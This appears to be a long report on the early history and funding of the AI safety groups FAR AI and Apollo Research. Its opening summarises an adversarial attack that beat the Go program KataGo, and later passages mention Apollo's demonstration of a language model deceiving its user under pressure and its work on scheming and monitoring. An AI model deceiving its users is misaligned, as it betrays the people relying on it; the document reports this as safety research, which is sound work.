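Their first successful attack exploited the way Go ends, which is when both players pass. KataGo would pass while a few of the attacker's stones still stood inside a large area KataGo controlled. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, the area didn't count while those stones remained. The attacker then passed too, and won with one small corner of its own. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took only 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

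A Go player could fairly call that a technicality, since human opponents would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them. The researchers therefore modified KataGo so that it could no longer lose by passing too early, and trained a new attacker against the modified version. The new attacker won by ordinary capture. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo left exposed until a single move captured them all.

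This second attacker won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. The modified version still lost 95.7 percent of its games with 4,096 steps of search per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo lost 72 percent even with ten million steps. The paper's headline figure is a win rate above 97 percent against KataGo at superhuman settings.

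Even amateurs can beat the attacker, so it is not simply a better Go program. Human experts learned the ring method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. Training KataGo further against the attack did not remove its underlying weakness.

Wang and colleagues had picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. A program that learns by playing against itself has many chances to find its own weaknesses, and Go rewards players for finding their opponents' weaknesses. If blunders like these survive in such a program, other AI systems may well have some too, and making a system more capable won't reliably remove them. The experiment doesn't settle how far this applies to systems that do something other than play board games.

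The project suited FAR AI's founding idea quite well. Training its attackers took up to 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, or roughly 2,200 days on a single high-end graphics chip, which is a lot for a doctoral student to find. Tony Wang, the first author, was at MIT, and five of the eleven authors listed FAR AI as an affiliation. But Gleave shared first authorship, and the method extended his own 2020 research on opponents that make AI agents fail. The project is good evidence that a team of engineers could speed up a promising line of research, but weaker evidence that FAR AI could do this for outsiders.

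By late 2023, FAR AI researchers were testing whether repeated rounds of defensive training, or a different kind of network, would fix the weakness. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and others were starting to study the networks' internal workings to find out why the weakness existed.

### FAR AI in December 2023

Seventeen months after the launch, FAR AI was doing most of its research in-house. It now called itself an incubator and accelerator, and said it chose research that was too big for a lone academic and of little interest to companies. It still often worked with outside researchers, but as collaborators. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports 12 full-time staff and 13 academic papers. FAR AI's research summary from the previous month includes the language-feedback method that Jérémy Scheurer and Perez had begun at New York University, so some of the 13 papers were probably also university work.

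Fewer than half of the staff were researchers or engineers. Gleave was chief executive and Karl Berzins was chief operating officer. They led five technical staff, three people in operations and the equivalent of one and a half in communications. The operations team had two large jobs besides supporting the research.

FAR AI's shared office in Berkeley, FAR.Labs, opened in March 2023 and had about 40 members by December. Most came from four organisations, including FAR AI, the think tank AI Impacts and MATS. Members got desks, meeting rooms, meals and a weekly seminar.

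FAR AI also ran events. It helped to organise the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, where leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed a statement calling for action on AI research and governance. In December it brought 140 machine-learning researchers to a workshop in New Orleans in the days before NeurIPS, one of the field's biggest conferences. FAR AI aimed its workshops at people who didn't already work on safety, and most of those who attended this one probably didn't.

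FAR AI had also built its own computing cluster, which partner organisations could use. The cluster, the office and the events preserved part of the original plan, because they helped researchers whom FAR AI didn't employ. They were also easier to share than engineers, since forty people can use an office at once, but an engineer who joins one project is no longer available for another.

### Two lists of founders

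FAR AI's leadership changed along with its work. In 2022 the Fund for Alignment Research described itself as a nonprofit led by Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi. FAR AI's current website lists Gleave (in the profile *Adam Gleave*) and Berzins as co-founders. The profile *Ethan Perez* describes him as a research scientist at Anthropic who "previously collaborated with FAR.AI".

That is a modest description of someone whose project received the first known grant. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "co-founder" refers to the people who built the independent organisation, FAR AI, Inc., rather than the sponsored project that came before it. This is a guess, because FAR AI hasn't explained its use of the word. The 2022 announcement doesn't call anyone a founder, and "led by" could cover people who mainly directed the organisation's research as well as those who ran it day to day. The early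 grants are better evidence of FAR AI's origins than the job titles it assigned later, and Perez appears first in them.

### Apollo Research's launch plan

Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023, with an office in London and eight initial members. It focused on deception by AI models, a much narrower subject than FAR AI's. In a longer version of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, it called detecting such deception the most important and tractable step towards preventing several kinds of catastrophe.

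Apollo planned two research arms, one of which would test models' behaviour. It thought testing directly for deception would be difficult and possibly dangerous, so it meant to test for the parts of deception separately: whether a model has goals, can reason about how to reach them, and understands its own situation. Apollo compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one.

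The other arm would work on interpretability. Apollo expected that capable enough models would eventually be able to fool any test of behaviour, so evaluators would need to look inside the models. Existing interpretability methods weren't good enough to use on the best models of 2023. The two arms would therefore start separately and combine later, once the methods improved and AI companies agreed to give outsiders deeper access.

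Apollo also made the unusual promise that if it audited potentially dangerous models and found its tools inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against building or releasing such models. Apollo's recent posts include Marius Hobbhahn's warning to the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading, which partly fulfils that promise.

Apollo's main obstacle was money. It estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year, and initially said it could make good use of $4 million to $6 million more. On 4 June, after revising its hiring plans, it raised the latter estimate to between $7 million and $10 million. The same month, Open Philanthropy recommended a start-up grant of slightly more than $1.4 million.

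Apollo intended to leave its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, after six to twelve months, but had not decided whether to become an ordinary nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money it could raise and whether it could find a product that people would pay for and would also make AI safer. Possible products were audits, red-teaming and interpretability tools.

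A reader asked why Apollo had chosen to be a nonprofit when audits would probably be lucrative, and was told that it hadn't chosen yet. But Apollo wrote in its announcement that "in an optimal world" it would be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, because trying to maximise profit from safety work "introduces obvious perverse incentives". If it did become a company, it would make sure it had no legal duty to maximise profit and would pick investors who shared its goals, though it wasn't sure that even this would be enough.

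The announcement doesn't specify the perverse incentives. A company that sells safety tools may be tempted to be lenient with paying clients, and it also has a reason to work on problems that customers already know they have. Careful investors can't do much about either incentive, and even as a charity, Apollo would face the temptation to be lenient if it charged for audits.

### What the fiscal sponsors supplied

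The two organisations had very different sponsors. FAR AI's sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, takes on charitable projects of almost any kind, including arts groups, religious causes and disaster relief. According to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund*, it first sponsored a project in 2015 and now has about 600. Apollo was one of seven projects sponsored by Rethink Priorities in 2023, along with Epoch and an institute concerned with insect farming (Greig and Fargo, 2023, *Seeking Expressions of Interest for Special Projects Next Year*).

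| | FAR AI's sponsor: Players Philanthropy Fund | Apollo's sponsor: Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects | Most charitable purposes, with a budget of at least $30,000 a year | Those that fit its own mission |
| Fee | 6 percent of money paid in | A fee, with no rate in its advertisements |
| Money and compliance | Accounts, tax filings and other back-office work | The same, plus help with budgets |
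| Staff | FAR AI could use only contractors | Could employ a project's staff in the US or the UK |
| Recruitment | FAR AI did its own | Could run hiring rounds and apply for visas |

Players Philanthropy Fund's *Fiscal Sponsorship* advertises that an applicant can become a sponsored project in under two weeks. In 2021 Perez had a grant on the way and four engineers to hire, so a quick and fairly cheap host made sense. The arrangement suited a larger organisation less well. FAR AI was asking people to help build an institution as contractors with little job security, and those terms are better suited to a short project.

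Rethink Priorities did far more, giving each project a dedicated contact and having the equivalent of five full-time staff working on sponsored projects in 2023. In Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Chris Akin, Apollo's chief operating officer, said that with this support Apollo had launched "far more quickly than we could have on our own". This is a testimonial in an advertisement, but it's easy to believe. Eight people starting work in London for an American charity need British contracts, a payroll and possibly visas, and few new research groups have anyone who knows how to arrange these.

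Apollo Research told donors on its website that Rethink Priorities would pass on 100 percent of their gifts. Rethink Priorities charged for its services, so Apollo presumably paid the fee separately.

The closer relationship also brought more rules. Sponsored projects had to follow Rethink Priorities' employment practices, including its conflict-of-interest policy. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that its projects lose some flexibility, but argued that new organisations mind this less because they have many other decisions to make. Apollo seems to have minded more as it grew. By the end of 2024, it expected leaving Rethink Priorities to bring more autonomy, lower costs and governance suited to its needs.

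Rethink Priorities would help coordinate grant applications, but it would not write them or speak to funders on behalf of its projects. Apollo's leaders had to do that work themselves, and it took far more of their time than they had expected.

FAR AI later became a sponsor itself. By 2024 it was hosting the Safe AI Forum, the team that organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to FAR AI's *2024 Year in Review* (2024).

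### What the founding plans got wrong

FAR AI's main mistake was to expect that lending engineers to outside researchers would become its core business. It has never said publicly why it moved away from this. Part of the reason may be that FAR AI wanted to recruit, train and manage the team and decide which projects deserved it, which left the outside researcher to supply little more than the idea, and it is simpler to hire people who have ideas. The early partners were also students and recent graduates, who tend to move on, and Perez had added Anthropic to his affiliations by March 2023.

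Pour's notes on the October 2023 interview list an "agency model to support AI safety researchers" among Gleave's suggestions for useful work. That sounds very similar to what FAR AI itself had offered the year before, so Gleave may have thought researchers still needed this support even though FAR AI was providing less of it.

FAR AI also grew more slowly than its founders had hoped. In 2022 they thought it had room to grow at least tenfold from six staff, but by the end of 2023 it had about doubled. Money was one constraint. FAR AI wanted to add up to five technical staff over the next year, but the funding it had secured comfortably covered only one or two.

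More is known about Apollo's mistakes, mainly because Apollo published a list of them. In its review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) particularly criticised its interpretability work. The team had tried to develop a new theory of how networks compute, and a method to go with it, in about nine months. It moved to large models before showing that the method worked on small ones, and the results were mostly negative. The launch plan already contained this error, since the team's stated priority was to scale up its experiments and "fail fast". Scaling up early slowed the team down, because when a large experiment didn't work, the team couldn't easily tell which part was at fault.

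Apollo had also kept this research private for six months, fearing it might help others build more powerful AI. The resulting loss of feedback did more harm than Apollo had expected, but it wasn't sure the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time. It also regretted not having official advisers, and by April 2024 it had appointed three: Tom McGrath, Owain Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo.

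Combining the two research arms did not work out as Apollo had planned. At the end of 2024 it was testing whether signals inside a model could reveal deception, and early results suggested that they could be one safeguard among several but weren't reliable alone. It was also developing a new way to break a network's parameters into simple parts, and hoped to become the leading centre for interpretability outside the big AI companies if a large funder paid for it. By May 2026 Apollo's teams worked on scheming, monitoring and governance. Lee Sharkey, who had led the interpretability work, had moved to the AI company Goodfire, where his team studies the same kind of parameter methods, according to MATS.

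Another early project may have been premature rather than mistaken. Apollo set out to show, from start to finish, how rewarding a model for results could make it deceptive. The project was far too big, so the team narrowed it to a small part of the question. Two years later, Apollo's research again centred on whether longer and more demanding training of this kind makes models misaligned.

The behavioural arm did much better. In November 2023 Apollo presented a demonstration of a language model deceiving its user under pressure at the British government's AI summit. The founders had wanted pilot projects with AI companies as soon as possible, and within its first year Apollo had tested OpenAI's system for customising models before its release. By then it also had a contract to build deception tests for Britain's AI Safety Institute.

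Apollo was too optimistic about money. In its launch announcement, it treated funding as a gap to close before it could start hiring, and it closed that gap almost at once. It then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and the bigger payroll needed new grants every year. Some strong candidates took jobs in industry because Apollo couldn't match the pay or promise a position quickly enough. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) records that the organisation still had no recurring commitments of a million dollars or more from philanthropists, and that fundraising was still taking its leaders away from research and management.

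Apollo's independence also came later than planned. The Apollo Research AI Foundation gained nonprofit status in the United States in late 2024, and Apollo expected to leave Rethink Priorities the following quarter. It announced its departure in January 2026, about twenty months after the latest date in the original plan, and left to become a company. As Apollo pointed out, it had discussed this possibility in public since 2023, but that year it had also said that it would rather not need customers' money at all.

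## The first grants, 2021 to 2024

Published grants to FAR AI and the project it grew out of totaled $15 million to $17.5 million from October 2021 to the end of 2024. Apollo Research, which started later, received about $5.2 million. Open Philanthropy supplied around two-thirds of each total or slightly more, and Jaan Tallinn supplied most of the rest.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Both publish entries about the grants, so the same grant can appear twice. For example, Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2024) and a page by Open Philanthropy describe the same $2,178,700 grant. The two organizations also list the October 2021 grant to Ethan Perez's project under different names. The table below counts each of these grants once.

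Most of the amounts come from the funders' own pages, such as Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* (2022) and *FAR AI* (2024), and Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2023). Two come from *FAR.AI* on Longterm Wiki, a website that republishes grant data.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI's predecessor | October 2021 | $425,800 | Perez's projects: four engineers and equipment | Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy |
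| FAR AI | August 2022 | $463,693 | Perez's projects, over 18 months | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | 2022 | $49,500 | Inverse Scaling Prize | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | 2022 | $50,000 | Interpretability research with Alex Tamkin | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | December 2022 | $625,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | March 2023 | $280,000 | FAR.Labs, the shared office | Open Philanthropy |
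| FAR AI | July 2023 | $460,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| FAR AI | 2023 | $100,000 | Tamkin's design for a more interpretable network | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | 2023 | $166,500 | Workshop before the NeurIPS conference | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | January 2024 | $645,750 | Projects mentored by Perez | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | 2024 | $2,400,000 | Projects mentored by Perez | Open Philanthropy |
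| FAR AI | July 2024 | $680,000 | Projects mentored by Perez; possibly the $2.4 million grant, revised | Longterm Wiki |
| FAR AI | April 2024 | $1,800,000 | FAR Futures (events and outreach), over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR AI | April 2024 | $2,160,000 | General support, over three years | Longterm Wiki |
| FAR AI | 2024 | $1,700,000 | FAR.Labs, over three years | Good Ventures |
| Apollo | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs | Good Ventures |
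| Apollo | May 2024 | $2,178,700 | General support | Good Ventures |

The $2.4 million and $680,000 entries probably describe a single grant that Open Philanthropy later cut by $1.72 million. They have the same purpose and almost the same wording, and both describe the grant as following the one from January 2024. If there had been two grants, the later entry would probably have mentioned the earlier one. The funder also updated the $680,000 figure in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's funding for FAR AI totals $9.6 million if this was a single grant, or $12.0 million if there were two.

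Between 24 and 39 percent of Open Philanthropy's money for FAR AI was for projects that Perez led, mentored or helped to run, even though he had joined Anthropic by 2023. The other research projects that Open Philanthropy named were those of Tamkin, an Open Philanthropy fellow who wanted to find a more interpretable alternative to the transformer, the network design behind leading language models. FAR AI was therefore still doing something close to its original job of hosting other people's research, although the 2024 grants paid for independent researchers rather than FAR AI's own engineers. FAR AI had to pay for its in-house research with general support or money from other funders.

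Open Philanthropy also moved its general support for FAR AI from the category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in 2022 to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" in 2024. It put that year's grants for the office and events in the same category. By then it seems to have valued FAR AI at least as much for bringing people into the field as for its research.

Open Philanthropy gave the two organisations similar amounts to get started. FAR AI received $1.51 million in three main grants over fourteen months, or $1.61 million including the two small grants from 2022. Apollo received $1.54 million all at once, a month after its launch, which was about $135,000 more than the funding gap it had announced for its first year.

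Team size explains much of the difference between the two grants, so Apollo's larger grant doesn't necessarily mean that Open Philanthropy trusted it more. Perez's first grant was for four engineers, or about $106,000 each including equipment. Apollo's came to about $192,000 for each of the eight people it had at launch. The comparison is rough, because Open Philanthropy doesn't say how long the 2021 grant was meant to last, and Apollo also had to pay for an office and management.

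The grants differed more in their conditions than in their amounts. FAR AI could spend its first two grants only on Perez's projects, and it received no unrestricted money from Open Philanthropy until December 2022. Apollo's first grant paid for setting up a whole organisation. If Perez's projects had gone badly, Open Philanthropy could have stopped funding them after a few papers, but withdrawing from Apollo after a year would have put most of its payroll at risk.

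### How the S-Process works

Tallinn's money reached both organisations mainly through rounds run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its panels of evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, had five or six members in 2022 and 2023, and twelve in 2024. SFF sets out the steps of the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", in announcements such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023):

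1. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. The estimate is a curve rather than a single number, because an organisation's first $100,000 usually does more good than its fifth.
2. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each of them directs.
3. An algorithm goes round the evaluators in turn. At each turn it assigns a little of one evaluator's money to the applicant where that evaluator thinks the next dollar would do most good, given what everyone has already assigned.
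4. The evaluators look at the results, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves.
5. After the last meeting the algorithm uses the final curves, and the funder can still adjust the amounts.

Suppose a funder lets two evaluators, Ana and Ben, direct $200,000 each. The applicants are a laboratory and a shared office. Ana and Ben rate the value of each successive $100,000 on a scale from 0 to 10:

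| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana on the office | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben on the laboratory | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben on the office | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory. Ben rates the laboratory's second $100,000 at 5 and the office's first at 1, so he also chooses the laboratory. On her next turn, Ana rates the laboratory's third $100,000 at 2 and the office's first at 5, so she chooses the office. Ben rates another $100,000 at 2 for the laboratory and 0 for the office, so he gives the last of his money to the laboratory.

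The laboratory receives $300,000 and the office $100,000, even though Ben thinks the office is nearly useless. Ana values the laboratory's first dollars more than Ben does, but she spends half her money on the office because Ben has already funded the part of the laboratory's budget that she cared about. If Ana had directed the whole $400,000, each applicant would have received $200,000. The real algorithm works the same way but in much smaller steps, and SFF has used steps of $1,000.

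SFF says the process is meant to favour applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a large recommendation doesn't show that the panel agreed. The $2 million that FAR AI received in early 2023 could reflect moderate support from six evaluators or strong support from one.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published slightly more detail. It ran a main panel of six and two panels of three, called the Freedom and Fairness tracks, and added a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone's. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the main panel accounted for $313,000 of FAR AI's $383,000 and $224,000 of Apollo's $251,000. The two smaller panels gave FAR AI $32,000 between them and Apollo nothing. The simulated evaluator accounted for the rest.

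### How Speculation Grants count

An SFF grant round takes months, and a new organisation may have to pay salaries before it ends. SFF therefore gives budgets to individuals called Speculators, who can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. SFF had about 20 Speculators in 2022 and about 40 by early 2025, and Tallinn funds all their grants.

A Speculation Grant is normally an advance on what the panel later recommends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* gives the rule. If an applicant has already received Y, and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further payment of

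max(0, Z − Y).

An applicant ends up with the larger of its Speculation Grants and the amount the panel later recommends. Perez's Language Model Safety Fund received two Speculation Grants, of $150,000 and $190,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. In the first round of 2022, the panel recommended $582,000, so $242,000 was still to come. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), the panel recommended only $15,000 in the same round for the Foresight Institute, which had already received $80,000. The institute kept the $80,000 and got nothing more.

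Speculators' budgets grow when a later panel values their grants highly, so they have a reason to anticipate the panel's views. This makes a Speculation Grant less useful as a separate opinion of an applicant, although Speculators can still back projects the panel is unlikely to favour.

By 2024 an applicant needed a Speculation Grant to be sure that the panel would consider its application. This probably explains why Apollo's Speculation Grant that year was only $10,000 and FAR AI's only $20,000.

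### Jaan Tallinn's money, round by round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first recommended money for FAR AI under its own name in its second round of 2022. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists FAR AI, Inc. as the charity receiving $524,000, so FAR AI probably had its own legal entity within several months of its public launch.

The second round of 2023 is the hardest to interpret because a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran at the same time. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, but they had different evaluators. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF's panel took them into account to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone, so the two sets of amounts can be added together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a third route for Apollo, through Survival and Flourishing Corp, a related company that handles some grants, including those to for-profit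 organisations.

| Round | Recipient | Total recommended | Speculation Grants included in the total | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | Language Model Safety Fund | $582,000 | $340,000 | SFF |
| 2022, second half | FAR AI | $524,000 | None listed | SFF |
| 2023, first half | FAR AI | $2,028,000 | $170,000 | SFF |
| 2023, first half | FAR.Labs | $1,063,000 | $380,000 | SFF |
| 2023, second half | FAR AI | $404,000 | None listed | SFF |
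| 2023, second half | FAR AI | $472,577 | None listed | Lightspeed |
| 2023, second half | Apollo | $490,000 | $490,000 | SFF |
| 2023, second half | Apollo | $277,169 | None listed | Lightspeed |
| 2023, second half | Apollo | $115,331 | None listed | Survival and Flourishing Corp |
| 2024 | FAR AI | $383,000 | $20,000 | SFF |
| 2024 | Apollo | $251,000 | $10,000 | SFF |

FAR AI's total is $5,456,577, and Apollo's is $1,133,500. SFF prints Speculation Grants and the first instalment of each Lightspeed grant in brackets after the total, which already includes them. Adding the bracketed figures would count that money twice, overstating FAR AI's total by $1.3 million and Apollo's by $740,000 (65 percent).

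These totals leave out three other amounts connected with FAR AI:

- SFF recommended $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum in 2024. FAR AI, Inc. was the receiving charity only because it was the forum's fiscal sponsor.
- Lightspeed recommended $187,500 for something called the "Gleave Alignment Summit". SFF's announcement doesn't name a receiving charity, so the money may or may not have gone to FAR AI.
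- In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), SFF calculated what its panels would have done with a bigger budget. FAR AI would have received another $110,000 if there had been $5 million more to distribute, and another $260,000 if there had been $10 million more. SFF published these figures as suggestions for other donors.

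Some of FAR AI's $5.5 million may have come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, rather than from Tallinn. The institute co-funded the first round of 2023, which accounts for $3.1 million of FAR AI's total, and SFF didn't publish who paid for which grant. The institute also contributed to the next round, but SFF split the amounts by funder that time, and the institute gave nothing to FAR AI or Apollo.

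SFF backed FAR AI as an organisation before Open Philanthropy did. The $582,000 it gave in the first half of 2022 was for general support, while Open Philanthropy was still paying only for Perez's engineers.

### Apollo's appeal on Manifund

In summer 2023, Apollo asked for about $600,000 on Manifund, a website where donors discuss projects in public. Some of these donors are *regrantors*, who decide how to spend money provided by other people. Apollo wanted to hire three more researchers or engineers. Each would cost $150,000 to $250,000 per year, including computing, visas and other expenses.

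Evan Hubinger contributed $100,000 to Apollo and Tristan Hume contributed $200,000. They decided on the amounts together, and both published their reasons. Hubinger wrote that Apollo's plan was close to his ideal for a new alignment organisation. He worried that Apollo might grow too quickly, and that a small laboratory might struggle to get access to the best models. He also declared a conflict of interest, because he had mentored Marius Hobbhahn. Hume cited the published work of Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, and thought that a London office could hire talented people who would have trouble getting American visas.

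Other people asked why Apollo needed Manifund. Austin Chen had heard almost universal praise for Apollo and expected larger funders to support it, so he wondered whether regrantors should concentrate on smaller and newer projects. Marcus Abramovitch strongly supported the application but couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF didn't fund Apollo fully. He also worried that nobody was coordinating how much Apollo should receive, so its leaders had to spend a lot of time raising as much as they could.

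Apollo replied that its popularity was part of the problem, because several funders had assumed that someone else would cover the gap, or had given less because they expected others to give more. With permission from its two biggest funders, it disclosed that it had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 in SFF Speculation Grants. Its other funders had given less than $200,000 in total. The combined funding was enough to pay the existing team for about a year, but not to hire everyone Apollo wanted.

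The $500,000 in Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* is almost certainly the $490,000 that SFF announced later, not extra money from Tallinn. The document also shows how ambitious Apollo was. Apollo thought it could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year and $10 million to $20 million in its second. For comparison, it pointed out that Redwood Research had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later. Apollo's known grants for 2023 came to $2.7 million.

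Apollo withdrew $310,249 from Manifund in 2023, about half of what it had asked for. Small donations later brought the total to $339,409, according to Manifund's list, *Apollo Research*. The last $10,000 is missing from an older version of the list and probably arrived around the end of 2024.

### FTX and the Long-Term Future Fund

FAR AI's one known link to FTX money was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's main vehicle for this kind of giving, supplied the prize money, as the organisers acknowledged in ACL's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*. The organisers advertised $250,000 in prizes in *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*.

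Entries for the second round closed on 27 October 2022, about two weeks before FTX went bankrupt. It isn't clear how much of the $250,000 the Future Fund paid. Open Philanthropy's $49,500 for the same contest may have replaced some of it, but the grant description doesn't mention the Future Fund. The prize money was for contestants, so it doesn't count as income for FAR AI here.

The Long-Term Future Fund's known grants went to Hobbhahn and Sharkey personally, before Apollo existed. Hobbhahn's 2022 stipend was $30,103 for nine months of independent research alongside his PhD, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. The grantmaking team that runs both funds now lists the founding of Apollo among the results of that stipend.

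Either organisation could have received money from the Long-Term Future Fund without the public knowing. The report by Bergal and colleagues, which covers sixteen months, leaves out 52 grantees who asked not to be listed publicly. Their grants totalled $1.41 million, an average of $27,000 each, and a grant of that size would probably make little difference to the total for Apollo or FAR AI.

### How much came from each funder

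The table below adds up the published grants. It gives two totals for FAR AI because of the uncertainty over Perez's projects in 2024.

| Funder | Apollo | FAR AI, if the two 2024 entries are one grant | FAR AI, if they are separate grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $3.71 million (71.6%) | $9.61 million (63.8%) | $12.01 million (68.8%) |
| Tallinn and co-funders, through SFF and related routes | $1.13 million (21.9%) | $5.46 million (36.2%) | $5.46 million (31.2%) |
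| Manifund donors | $0.34 million (6.5%) | None found | None found |
| Total | $5.19 million | $15.06 million | $17.46 million |

Apollo depended slightly more on Open Philanthropy than FAR AI did. The difference grows if FAR AI's total excludes the 2024 money for projects mentored by Perez, which FAR AI could not spend on its own plans. Open Philanthropy's share of that total then falls to 60 percent. Including the "Gleave Alignment Summit" would lower that share by less than one percentage point.

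The totals for the whole period hide large changes from year to year:

| Award year | Apollo's known grants | Open Philanthropy's share | FAR AI's known grants | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Not yet founded | — | $2.7 million | 59% |
| 2023 | $2.7 million | 56% | $5.0 million | 20% |
| 2024 | $2.4 million | 89% | $7.4 million to $9.8 million | 95–96% |

In 2023, four-fifths of FAR AI's new money came through SFF and Lightspeed, mostly from a single SFF round. In 2024, nearly all of its new money came from Open Philanthropy. SFF's budget doesn't explain the change, since SFF distributed about $20 million in its 2024 round, almost as much as SFF and Lightspeed together distributed in the second half of 2023.

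The S-Process may explain the smaller recommendation. Evaluators estimate the value of giving an applicant the next dollar, which falls when the applicant already has plenty of money. Open Philanthropy made several large grants to FAR AI in 2024, at least two of them in April, and the SFF panel met in the second half of the year. The panel could have recommended much less even if it thought as highly of FAR AI as before. The evaluators may also have preferred other applicants, but SFF doesn't publish their reasons.

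If this explanation is right, Tallinn's fortune gave both organisations some protection against losing Open Philanthropy's funding, because SFF's panel might have given more if Open Philanthropy had given less, but they could not count on this. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, Apollo's known grants for 2024 would have totalled $265,000, enough by Apollo's own cost estimate to pay for only one researcher for a year.

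FAR AI was in a safer position at the end of 2024, and the yearly figures somewhat overstate its dependence. Of its grants, $5.66 million was meant to last two or three years, so part of the money awarded in 2024 was for 2025 to 2027. Apollo's second grant has no published duration. Apollo reported that it had kept an average of nine months' spending in reserve since mid-2024, above its minimum target of six.

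All these figures are for recommended grants, which can differ from payments. SFF warns that some grants it announces might not happen if they are too difficult or slow to arrange. Open Philanthropy can also change an amount after publishing it. In July 2025, for example, it updated FAR AI's $2.16 million general support grant. Longterm Wiki doesn't give the original figure, so some of that money may have been added in 2025.

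Money from unnamed donors is a bigger gap. Apollo told Manifund's donors that it couldn't publish a full list of its funders, and didn't explain why. Adding the whole $200,000 it attributed to smaller funders in 2023 would lower Open Philanthropy's share from 72 to 69 percent. In its review of 2024, Apollo mentioned "numerous foundations and donors", as well as income from contracts with governments and AI companies, but gave no amounts.

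Apollo's payroll suggests this other income was substantial. Apollo had 15 full-time staff by spring 2024 and hired five more by December. The midpoint of its 2023 estimate for technical staff was $200,000 per person, and at that rate the known grants for 2024 would have paid for about twelve people. Savings from 2023, unpublished gifts or commercial contracts must have covered the rest.

Apollo would have needed another $2.2 million in unpublished gifts from other donors by the end of 2024 for Open Philanthropy's share of its grants to fall below half. FAR AI would have needed at least $4.1 million.

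## FAR AI's funding since 2025

FAR AI announced in January 2026 that funders had committed over $30 million to it during the previous year. That is about as much as all its earlier published grants combined. Those grants total between $27 million and $30 million, including $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in 2024 to pass on to other researchers.

The announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Safety Fund. FAR AI calls its funders a "diverse group" and doesn't say how much each gave, but figures from other sources suggest that Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money.

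### Plans for the money

FAR AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also plans to form a technical governance team to look for ways to check AI developers' claims that their systems are safe. New fellowships and internships would support at least 20 people a year. FAR AI's Alignment Workshops, where researchers discuss AI safety, would take place three times a year instead of twice and expand to Asia and the Global South. FAR AI hopes to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028.

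A commitment is a promise to pay, so FAR AI may not have received all of the $30 million by the end of 2025. Some of the money probably covers several years, and some of it depends on conditions. FAR AI spent $8.6 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data. At that rate, $30 million would last three and a half years, but doubling its research staff would almost certainly increase FAR AI's spending.

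### Jaan Tallinn's matching pledge

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $919,000 recommendation for FAR AI, about 3 percent of the $30 million total. Jaan Tallinn was the round's only funder. Apollo Research doesn't appear on the published list.

FAR AI had already won $200,000 of this as a Speculation Grant. The other $719,000 was a *matching pledge*, which Tallinn pays only if FAR AI raises money from other donors. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025 and set different rates for different recipients. It doesn't list FAR AI's rate, but its examples show how much the rate matters:

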